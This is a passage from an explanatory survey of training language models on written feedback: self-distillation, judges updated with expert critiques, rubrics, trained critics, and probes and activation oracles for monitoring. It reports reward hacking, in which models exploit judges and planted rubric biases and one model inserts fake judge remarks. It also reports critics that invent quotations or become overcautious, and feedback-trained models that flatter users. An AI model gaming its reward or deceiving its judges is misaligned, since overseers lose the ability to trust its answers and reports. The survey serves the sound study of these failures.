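The same update could thus reward the genuine source in the nap answer and penalise the fake one. Ordinary PPO gives its reward at the end of the answer, and the reward has less effect on tokens further from the end. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with typical settings, a mistake twenty tokens from the end carries 2.8 times as much weight when the penalty is applied at the mistake instead of at the end.

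They compared the method with PPO and ILF on three tasks, using Llama models with 8 billion weights.

| | Before reinforcement learning | ILF | PPO | Text2Grad, labels without a critique | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (overlap with human-written ones) | 19.5 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 27.5 | 29.1 |
| Programming (average % solved) | 61.1 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| Open questions (AlpacaEval, % preferred) | 22.6 | 30.1 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

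The fourth column of results is the most informative about the value of the written critique. In that test, GPT-4o marked passages without first reasoning and explaining, and the gain over PPO disappeared on two of the three tasks. The critique apparently helps by making the marks more accurate, since the policy receives only the marks. Marking about 70 per cent of the tokens, up from 30, lowered the summary score to 19.6 because many of the extra marks were on words that had little to do with quality.

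Models wrote the feedback in these tests, but the summary dataset also contains human comments from earlier work on ILF. The summary score was 28.6 with human feedback, slightly below the 29.1 with GPT-4o's feedback.

The small reviewing model is a weak point. On open questions, it found only 22 per cent of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as bad, and only 46 per cent of the tokens it marked matched GPT-4o's choice. Wang and colleagues argue that wrong marks corrupt learning, while missed tokens only slow it. By that argument, the model's precision should be higher than 46 per cent.

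Some comments are about something missing from a response, so no particular token is at fault. In one of the paper's examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out an author's fear of rejection, but the passages listed as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which are not obviously wrong. "Say when you are unsure" would have the same problem, because the nap answer contains no expression of doubt to reward.

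### Learning from the second attempt

Self-distillation means training a model to do unaided what it does when shown extra information. Here the information is a comment, and the model that has read it acts as teacher to the same model without it. *RL from Text Feedback*, the name Song and colleagues give to their setting, includes a method of this kind. The model writes a first answer $y_0$, receives a comment, and writes a second answer $y_1$. The update then changes the probability of the second answer as a reply to the original question:

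$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(x, y_1) - b)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\big].$$

$R$ is a reward, such as 1 for a correct solution, and $b$ is the average reward of the first answers. Training makes a second answer more likely as a first answer if its reward is above this average, and less likely if it is below, so the method uses the failed answers that ILF discards.

The choice of $b$ affects how much the model can learn from correct second answers. The standard practice is to compare the second answers with each other. But if the comments were so helpful that 95 per cent of second answers were right, all eight answers in a group would be right about two-thirds of the time. In those groups, no answer would beat the average, so the model would learn nothing. If only 30 per cent of the first answers were right, comparing the second answers with them would give every correct second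 answer a signal of +0.7.

The second answers come from a model that saw the comment, so an unbiased estimate would multiply each term by the ratio of the answer's probability without the comment to its probability with it. This ratio is unusable for long answers. If each of 300 tokens were only 2 per cent less likely without the comment, the whole answer would get a weight of about 0.002. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving the ratio out and accepting some bias.

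Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the comment on its answer as a side task during reinforcement learning. A model that can predict the comment "the second source does not exist" has presumably learned something about which sources exist. The model can also criticise its own drafts at run time. In tests, this helped for a few rounds before the benefit levelled off.

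The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote the comments. The table gives scores for first answers, with no comment in the prompt. The scores are percentages, except for the two writing tests, which use a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Before training | GRPO, scores only | GRPO on both attempts, with comments | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
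| Binary Matrix (grid puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The third column of results shows why the special update is necessary. When the model was shown comments during ordinary reinforcement learning, it mostly learned to use comments. Its first answers were hardly better than after training on scores alone, except on one puzzle. The special update's large gains are on puzzles where the test problems closely resemble the training problems. On mathematics, its advantage is a few points.

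The content of the comments mattered here too. Self-distillation did worse on both tasks where the researchers replaced each comment with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. But the commenter was roughly thirty times the learner's size, so part of the gain may come from a stronger model passing on some of what it knows. Training a model only to predict comments can also make it worse. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only to write critiques, using brief ones from GPT-5-nano, its average score on mathematics fell from 27.0 to 9.1 per cent.

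The reward $R$ is easy to compute for puzzles because they have right answers. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied second attempts to imitating people, which has no right answers. The model played, for example, a character in a novel, a pupil who makes typical mistakes or a negotiator with a private goal. A language model judged the attempts and wrote the feedback. GRPO then compared first and second attempts in one group, and a further update trained the model to make good use of feedback. Qwen3-8B's average score over ten tasks rose from 0.533 to 0.726, compared with 0.678 for GRPO alone. GRPO alone scored slightly higher on two tasks, including the simulated pupils. In the negotiations, training on scores alone made the model worse at keeping its character's secrets, while training with feedback largely avoided this. A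 language model also scored those negotiations, so the results reflect such judges' preferences and may not match what people would find lifelike.

### Marking the first attempt again

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without the second answer. Their method, SDPO, puts the feedback into the prompt and runs the model over its original answer again, recording how likely each token now is. Where the feedback makes no difference, the two sets of probabilities agree. Where they differ, training moves the model without the feedback towards the model with it, by minimising

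$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\Big\|\; \mathrm{stopgrad}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big).$$

Here $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. "Stopgrad" means the update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Without it, the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore feedback.

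One position in the nap answer is enough to see what this does. Suppose the assistant is about to start its second reference, and gives the invented author's name a probability of 0.6. With the comment in the prompt, the same name at the same position has a probability of 0.1. The training signal for that token is the logarithm of the ratio,

$$\log\frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx -1.79,$$

and the minus sign means "less of this". The full loss looks at the alternatives as well. To keep the sum short, the last row treats all remaining tokens as one.

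| Next token | Without the comment | With the comment | Signal | Push on the token's raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented author's name | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 | −0.47 |
| The start of "I am not sure of a second source" | 0.1 | 0.7 | +1.95 | +0.29 |
| Anything else | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.41 | +0.18 |

The loss at this position is the negative of the average signal, weighted by the probabilities without the comment: $0.6 \times 1.79 - 0.1 \times 1.95 + 0.3 \times 0.41 \approx 1.00$. Gradient descent then changes each token's raw score, from which the model computes its probability, in proportion to the token's current probability times the sum of its signal and the loss. For the invented name, this product is $0.6 \times (-1.79 + 1.00) = -0.47$. The score in the last row rises at first, even though the teacher gives that row a lower probability, because much of the probability taken from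 the invented name goes there. Later steps reverse this as the admission of doubt becomes more probable.

GRPO would give a signal of −0.5 to every token of an answer that scored 0.5 below its group's average. In SDPO, a token gets a signal of zero if the comment leaves its probability unchanged. In an example from the paper, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$ and received the comment "Don't include n." The negative signal fell almost entirely on the part of the code that sets the end of the range.

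The main test used 131 recent competitive programming problems. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct solution whenever another of the model's own attempts had found one. None of it came from people or a commenting model. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent with GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final level with a quarter as many attempts. Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers, which is close to ILF, gave a score of 42.7 per cent.

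The error messages and the model's own correct solutions each contributed something to this gain that the other lacked. In a shorter run, the model reached 39.9 per cent with error messages alone, 42.6 with its own correct solutions alone, and 48.3 with both, so the solutions helped at least as much as the messages. Hübotter and colleagues also averaged the signals over each answer, so that every token in it got the same value, as in GRPO. That version still beat GRPO but did worse than the full method, so the information in the feedback and its token-by-token application both helped.

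Training is unstable when the teacher changes with every update. When the current model was its own teacher, accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent and training eventually broke down. Accuracy peaked at 48.8 per cent with a frozen copy of the starting model as teacher, and at between 49.3 and 50.6 per cent with a teacher that slowly followed the student.

SDPO can only make permanent the changes that feedback already produces when it is in the prompt. If a model repeats its mistake after a correct comment, as even strong models sometimes do, teacher and student agree and there is nothing to learn. This fits the finding that SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size. The advantage was small on the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. If a false comment leads the model to abandon a correct answer, the training signal is clear but pushes the model toward the wrong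 answer.

SDPO and Luo and colleagues' method both condition the model on the question and a comment, but a negative comment plays opposite roles in them, solely because the prompts are worded differently. In Luo and colleagues' method, the comment describes the answer the model should write, so "incoherent and incomplete" leads it to write a bad one. In SDPO, the prompt presents the comment as a remark on an earlier attempt and includes a request for a correct solution.

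### Learning from what users type next

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loss to users' follow-up messages. The user's next message replaces the feedback, and the model is prompted to let this future message guide its answer. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet.", the user complains, and the signal penalises the extra words.

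The study used about 14,000 real conversations between people and older OpenAI models, from a collection filtered for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for changes. It is the only one of the recent studies here that relies mainly on comments by people. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on all five benchmarks. For example, it rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on following precise instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding questions. Two Olmo3 models gained less.

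Copying the answers in the conversations can't explain these gains. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, because the answers came from weaker models and had often annoyed the users. Filtering the conversations helped but was not essential. When trained on a random sample, Qwen3-8B still rose to 50.7 on AlpacaEval, though its score on the hard questions fell by 0.6 points. Unrelated messages do little damage because they barely change the probabilities. When a user asked for an email and then sent a multiplication problem, the signal was close to zero throughout the email.

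Kleine Buening and colleagues also used the method to adapt a model to a single user, this time simulated by a language model. When the user liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, a judge model preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95 per cent after 200. When the user's preferences were reversed, the model adapted to the new ones.

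The method has no independent standard for a good answer. The researchers show that, under idealised assumptions, it maximises whatever the user wants, and some users want to be told they are right. They warn that people could also deliberately steer a continually learning model towards unsafe behaviour.

### When a lesson spreads too far

People seldom specify how widely their comments apply. "Say when you are unsure" is sensible advice for nearly every question, but "too long" may come from someone reading on a phone. *RLVF* (Stephan et al., 2024) studied this problem using comments such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. Models given such a comment in the prompt also applied it where it didn't belong, and training on the resulting answers would make the mistake permanent.

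The remedy was to have a language model define the comment's scope by inventing requests to which the comment applies and others to which it does not. On the requests where it applies, preference training favours answers that follow the comment over the original answers. On the rest, training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With comments from both people and GPT-4, the trained model followed them about as well as a prompted model did and overgeneralised 30 per cent less. However, the method requires extra work for each comment, and the language model has to guess correctly what the commenter meant.

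Later methods mostly lack such a safeguard. In Luo and colleagues' online stage, favourable comments often praised an answer for being concise. The model then wrote shorter answers, received more praise for concision, and trained on those answers. Answers kept shrinking and training became unstable. On mathematics problems, where longer working tends to help, the model was becoming concise at the expense of other qualities. The researchers solved this by removing comments about length, but this fix depends on someone noticing which comments are causing the problem.

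Self-distillation updates the model's answer to a particular prompt, but all prompts share the same weights, so training on one task can affect others. After SDPO training on programming, Qwen3-8B's score on a creative-writing test fell from 13.7 to 11.1. GRPO lowered it slightly more, to 10.8. Follow-up messages can also be ambiguous, because a user may have changed their mind. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and the signal penalises "Hey" and "Quick". The researchers expect the model to write more formally the next time someone needs help with a work email. If the user had originally asked for a friendly note, that update would penalise the model for following the instruction, and the next user who wants a friendly note would get a stiffer one.

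Their benchmarks would show a broad loss of ability, but they don't test whether a preference learned from emails to a boss also affects emails to a friend. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the prompt containing the user's message could also include principles for interpreting it. The model might then discount a message that asks for flattery, or one that applies only to a single email, before the message changes its weights.

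## Can written feedback make scarce expert judgement go further?

Turning comments directly into weight changes works best when nearly every answer has a comment, and reinforcement learning can use a hundred thousand answers. An expert, such as a sleep researcher judging answers about naps, might comment on a few hundred. To make those comments go further, a developer can use them to instruct or train a judge, a language model that scores answers, and use its scores as the reward. The score is then a proxy reward, and the model being trained is likely to learn to give answers that the judge scores too highly.

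### Pausing to ask the expert again

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, designed a training loop that expects this to happen.

1. The model trains against a cheap judge until the expert's scores start to fall, a sign of over-optimisation.
2. Training stops, and the expert comments on a sample of the model's latest answers.
3. The researchers update the judge with those comments, and training resumes.

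In one test, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Each judge started as a copy of the model it was judging. The expert, a stronger model rather than a human, wrote a long critique of each text and then scored it out of 100. Claude Opus 4.1 filled this role for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans.

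To see how much a perfect judge would achieve, Ye and Benton also trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 scores, far more than a human expert could supply, and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The performance gap recovered is the share of that improvement that a cheaper method achieves:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{R_{\text{method}} - R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{direct}} - R_{\text{start}}}.$$

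For example, a method that improves the stories by 31 points recovers 31/39, or about 80 per cent. The table also shows how many times more expert samples direct training needed than each method.

| | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: saving | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without expert comments | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Rewriting the writer's own instructions, as in GEPA | 0% | – | 25% | – |
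| Judge with a rubric | up to 35% | 50-fold | about 35% | 30-fold |
| Fine-tuned judge, smaller budgets | about 80% | up to 20-fold | 100% | 10-fold |
| Fine-tuned judge, largest budget | 100% | 3-fold | 100% | – |

The judge in the first row had the expert's grading instructions but none of its comments. The models exploited this judge within a few hundred steps. The figures of 8 and 39 per cent are for the best point before performance declined. Ye and Benton found that point by having the expert check the models every 50 to 100 steps.

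### Comments in the judge's prompt

The least resource-intensive way to update a judge is to change its prompt. Ye and Benton gave Opus ten answers, along with its own critiques and the judge's, and had it write a rubric, a marking guide meant to correct the judge's blind spots. Rubrics made from the same material varied a lot in quality, so they generated 20 for the stories and 10 for the plans, then combined the three that agreed best with the expert on separate answers. They used most of their expert samples for this selection and for checking for over-optimisation.

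They also derived a reason to select by agreement. Suppose a training step changes each answer's probability in proportion to $A_{\text{judge}}$, the number of points by which the judge scores it above the average for its prompt. The expert's average score then changes by approximately

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}[\,R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{judge}}\,],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the expert gives two equally likely stories 80 and 40, and the judge puts them 5 points above and 5 below average, the expectation is $(80 \times 5 - 40 \times 5)/2 = 100$, so training should help. If the judge reverses their order, the expectation is −100. In practice the estimate was too optimistic and often predicted improvement while the expert's scores were falling. One possible reason is that stories can suddenly become incoherent or far too long.

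For the stories, rubrics raised the share of the gap recovered from 8 to 35 per cent, and nearly all of that gain came before the second rubric update. For the plans, the judge did slightly worse with rubrics than without any comments. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable judge benefits less from explicit guidance.

Showing the judge five complete examples of expert grading largely failed, because the models exploited this judge even faster than one with a rubric. Using separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35 per cent with around 5,000 expert samples, but the same approach did not help with the plans. It made no difference whether the expert commented on random answers or on those where the judge was least certain.

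### Training the judge on the comments

Fine-tuning worked much better. The judge learned to write the expert's critique and score for each answer, and every few hundred steps it trained on critiques of the model's newest answers. But the first batch of critiques had to be large. After fine-tuning on a small number, the Qwen judge agreed with the expert less than before.

Ye and Benton ran two further tests on the stories to see how much the comments themselves matter. They trained one judge on only the expert's scores, with as much data as in their largest run. Each update brought this judge back into agreement with the expert, but in every round the model began to exploit it within 200 steps. Another judge, trained on only the comments, did as well as a judge trained on both. The comments therefore seem to contain most of what a judge needs. However, the score-only judge had to give its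 score immediately, whereas the others wrote a critique first, so some of their robustness may come from reasoning before scoring.

Returning to the expert during training also helped. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the original model, a judge that had been given critiques of only that model's stories could not recover the full gap, but judges from the second and third rounds could, presumably because they had been given critiques of the faults that training produces. Updating during training can also save labels without written comments. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) continually updated a reward model using only choices between answers.

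### Replacing Opus with a person

Even with these savings, people may still have too much work. The story rubrics took about 3,000 expert samples, a fiftieth of what direct training needed, so the twentyfold saving would mean about 7,500 samples. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, experienced contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to critique one piece of code. At that pace, 7,500 critiques would take one person more than three years of full-time work. A short story takes less time to review, but an experiment plan might take at least as long.

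Using Opus as the expert also makes the task easier in ways that are hard to measure. Its scores for the same story varied by only 4 or 5 points, and it followed one written description of good taste, while human experts disagree with each other. Haiku and Opus come from the same company and may share standards, which could be why the Haiku judge did so well without any of the expert's comments. Success was also measured by Opus's scores, so a method that recovers 100 per cent of the gap matches direct training on those scores, including any errors in them. With only two tasks and one or two runs per method, small differences in the table mean little.

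*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) used comments from people to guide a simulated agent, not to train a language model. The 26 participants watched the agent cross a grid of 50 squares in ten steps. Only the participants could see the path it was supposed to follow. They wrote a comment after each attempt, and GPT-4o converted it into labels for individual squares. For example, it could convert "Go above the clock" into a good label for the square above the clock. The reward model initially gave each square a 0.5 probability of being on the path, and one good label raised this to 0.75. The agent then planned its best route using the new estimates.

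At first the comments worked no better than asking participants which of two routes they preferred. Many participants wrote comments GPT-4o couldn't interpret, such as telling the agent to follow the grey path, which it couldn't see. The researchers then gave participants two paragraphs of advice, asking them to say which places were good or bad and to avoid comparisons with earlier attempts. After four comments written with this advice, the agent followed the path perfectly in 25.5 per cent of runs. It never did so after four preferences, or after four comments written without the advice.

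Comments had a clear advantage over scores because people could use them to point to squares the agent had never visited. After a single comment, the agent did better than one that had received the true reward for every square on its route. With a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's cube, ten comments also worked better than ten preferences. However, the study doesn't show that comments save people time, because it counts interactions, and writing a comment takes longer than picking a route. Even with the advice, about 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, and the labels from two people commenting on the same grid overlapped by only 22 per cent.

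### Feedback written once for every answer

Using a rubric or a constitution takes far less expert time per answer, because someone writes it once and a judge can then apply it to any number of answers. A constitution is a list of general principles, such as honesty. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses such a list to produce example answers and preference labels for training. A rubric is more specific. For the nap question, it might give points for citing at least one real study and for admitting uncertainty. The judge adds up the points, and the total becomes the reward.

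*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes rubrics in which experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt. The experts also adjusted each prompt until it was neither too easy nor too hard for current models, since tasks at either extreme teach a model little. The paper argues that a small number of such prompts can replace a lot of ordinary data, but it calls the supporting comparison suggestive because the models and training methods differed.

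A good rubric doesn't remove the judge's own biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the normal rubric score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of task and bias. On a test of health questions, training without any bonus raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

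The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to start earlier when good answers already tended to have the feature, such as references in an answer about naps. This is probably because training on the unbiased part of the score also made the feature more common. Because the researchers planted the biases, the experiment shows how a model exploits them but not how often judges have them.

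### Teaching a critic to criticise

A critic, a model that comments on answers, can help a judge or an expert notice such problems. But someone has to check the critic's comments, which is difficult when the subject is hard. McAleese and colleagues solved this problem for CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code, by planting the faults themselves.

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
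2. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Knowing where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it.
3. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT trained against it.

McAleese and colleagues found that contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. The human reviewers were ordinary paid contractors, and the researchers expected that some people could do better than the models of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* adds that the answers were quite short and that supervising agents on long tasks would need other methods.

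*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critic models without human comments. A second model, whose weights stayed fixed, answered a mathematics problem, read the critique and revised its answer. The researchers tried three versions of the obvious reward for the critic, which is based on the result of the revision.

| First answer → revision | Reward for a right revision | Reward for improvement | Reward for correction |
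|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious. It mostly encouraged the other model to keep its answer, which protected right answers but left many wrong ones uncorrected. Under the third reward, the critic became aggressive. It corrected more mistakes but also led the model to change right answers. None of the three directly rewards the critic for judging whether the first answer was right.

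Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic on that judgement alone before rewarding it for good revisions, and kept a smaller reward for correct judgements in the second stage. With Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 45.7 per cent without a critic, 53.9 with the better of two earlier reinforcement-learning methods and 58.4 with theirs. Their critic judged 85.2 per cent of first answers correctly, compared with 71.4 for the earlier method. On another test, accuracy fell from 63.4 per cent without a critic to 59.5 with one that had only imitated sample critiques. The method depends on problems with known answers, which stories and research plans don't have.

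A critic can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had AI judges pick the better of two answers and compared their explanations with critiques written by people. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26 per cent of the cases where it picked the right answer, and a much smaller judge did so in 44 per cent. A judge choosing between two answers can often guess correctly, and training that rewards only the verdict reinforces the guess and whatever critique came with it.

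The researchers therefore gave the judge an extra reward when the main points of its critique matched those of a person's critique. This raised its accuracy on one set of human preferences from 71.3 to 73.8 per cent. They then trained two further models, one using this judge and the other using a judge trained without the extra reward. Other language models preferred the first model's answers in 52 per cent of comparisons and the second's in 39 per cent, and the rest were ties. Few datasets contain human critiques, so the researchers trained a small additional model to predict how well a critique would match a human one. This model stayed accurate only when they kept updating it as the judge changed, much as Ye and Benton had to keep updating theirs.

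### When the critic is wrong

A false criticism can spoil one answer in a conversation, but a critic that regularly makes the same mistake during training can teach it to the model. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques identified more real bugs but also invented more. OpenAI could adjust this balance when generating critiques, but could not eliminate the invented bugs. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they rejected caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. The model receiving the criticism can also learn to resist false criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) trains for this by basing part of the reward on whether an answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after a critique.

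Critics can also learn to mislead when their reward depends on persuading someone. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert remarks that appeared to come from the judge. About 90 per cent of its answers contained them by 30 per cent of the way through training, and its accuracy eventually fell as its reward rose. The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, which received more reward the less the judge believed the answer. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and did not decline with further training. The peak was 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when the model was trained on the true answers.

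Training did not make the critic honest, however. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did so and often objected to ambiguous wording. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first model reply to the critic restored much of the lost accuracy, though the replies used capital letters and accusations alongside mathematical arguments.

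## What can be read from a model's internal states, and how reliable is the reading?

Critics and judges work from text, so a model that gives good answers for bad reasons can satisfy them. Activations may contain information that the text leaves out, but one activation in a large model is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. Tools for interpreting these lists range from the simplest, which gives a single number for a concept chosen in advance, to the most expressive, which produces several paragraphs of English. More expressive tools can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but they can also make claims that have no basis in the activation.

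### From two averages to a probe

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to average the activations of examples that have the concept, average those of examples that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose each example's activations consisted of only two numbers, and someone had labelled six of the nap assistant's citations.

| Citation | Activation | Score from difference of means | Linear probe reading |
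|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.12 |
| Genuine | (3, 2) | 2 | 0.12 |
| Genuine | (5, 4) | 4 | 0.12 |
| Invented | (1, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Invented | (3, 4) | 4 | 0.88 |
| Invented | (5, 6) | 6 | 0.88 |

The activations for genuine citations average (3, 2) and those for invented ones average (3, 4), so the difference is (0, 2). An activation's score along this direction is its second number. The midpoint between the two average scores is 3, so the natural rule is to flag any citation that scores above 3. This rule classifies four of the six citations correctly, but it misses the invented one at (1, 2) and flags the genuine one at (5, 4).

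Both errors occur because something unrelated to honesty, perhaps how technical the passage is, raises both numbers together. A linear probe can correct for this because training picks the weights that best separate the examples. With $\mathbf{w} = (-2, 2)$ and $b = 0$, the probe gives every invented citation $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ and every genuine one $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$. The first number doesn't indicate invention on its own, but subtracting it from the second removes the unrelated influence.

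A probe uses thousands of numbers, so it can also pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends testing probes on data that differ from the training data. It also points out that a probe can only find what its builders were looking for.

### Decoding, use and calibration

If a probe separates genuine from invented citations on new examples, the distinction can be decoded from the model's activations, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Even if the output changes, the model may not normally use the distinction, because a large enough change to the activations may affect the output in a way that never happens in normal operation.

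Calibration is a claim about the number itself. A reading is calibrated if it matches how often the concept is present, so that 93 per cent of citations with a reading of 0.93 are invented. This can fail even when the probe and the model stay the same. Suppose a probe is well calibrated on a test set in which half the citations are invented. At a reading of 0.93, the odds of invention are 0.93/0.07, or about 13.3 to 1. Now suppose that only 2 per cent of the citations real users receive are invented. The starting odds fall from 1 to 2/98, and the odds at the same reading become

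$$13.3 \times \frac{2}{98} \approx 0.27,$$

which is a probability of about 21 per cent. The probe still ranks suspicious citations above innocent ones, but deleting every citation with this reading would remove nearly four genuine sources for each invented one.

### Features found without labels

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to choose the concepts first. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

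$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j f_j\, \mathbf{d}_j.$$

Each $f_j$ is the strength of one feature, and training pushes most of these strengths to zero. A person or a language model looks at the passages where a feature is strongest and gives it a name, such as "chocolate in recipes". The name is a guess, which researchers can test by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The dictionary can lack a feature for the concept an investigator needs.

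Simpler methods compete well for monitoring a known problem. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that asking the model was a reasonable baseline when extra computation was available at run time. Probes could do substantially better than asking if they had enough training data. When computation was limited, probes built on sparse autoencoder features beat probes on raw activations.

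### Asking another model about the activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in ordinary language about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles from copies of the models they wanted to inspect.

1. The inspected model processes a prompt, and the software saves its activations at one layer.
2. The oracle receives a prompt with one placeholder for each saved activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
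3. At an early layer of the oracle, the software adds each saved activation $\mathbf{v}$ to the oracle's own activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the matching placeholder, after rescaling it to the same length:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

4. The oracle writes its answer.

The arithmetic is the same as in steering, but the inspected model is unaffected. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a system prompt, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the saved activations.

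Researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracles named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of internal inspection. On models that followed hidden instructions, the lead was smaller, at 59 per cent to 52. For one of the three kinds of secret tested, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracles.

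Other researchers have found the answers hard to rely on. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, many are too vague to be proved wrong, and asking the oracle for specifics produces made-up ones. Many apparent successes also come from text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the words near the activation and paraphrases them. For example, an oracle asked about the nap answer might recover the citation, classify it as dubious from the text alone, and output that the assistant has doubts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that training on questions that can't be answered by text inversion modestly reduces vagueness and invented details.

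An oracle's stated confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran the secret-word test 6,000 times per method on each of four oracles. The last three rows of the table show the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

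| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when writing freely | 41% | 23% | 22% | 43% |
| Correct when scoring 20 candidate words | 65% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
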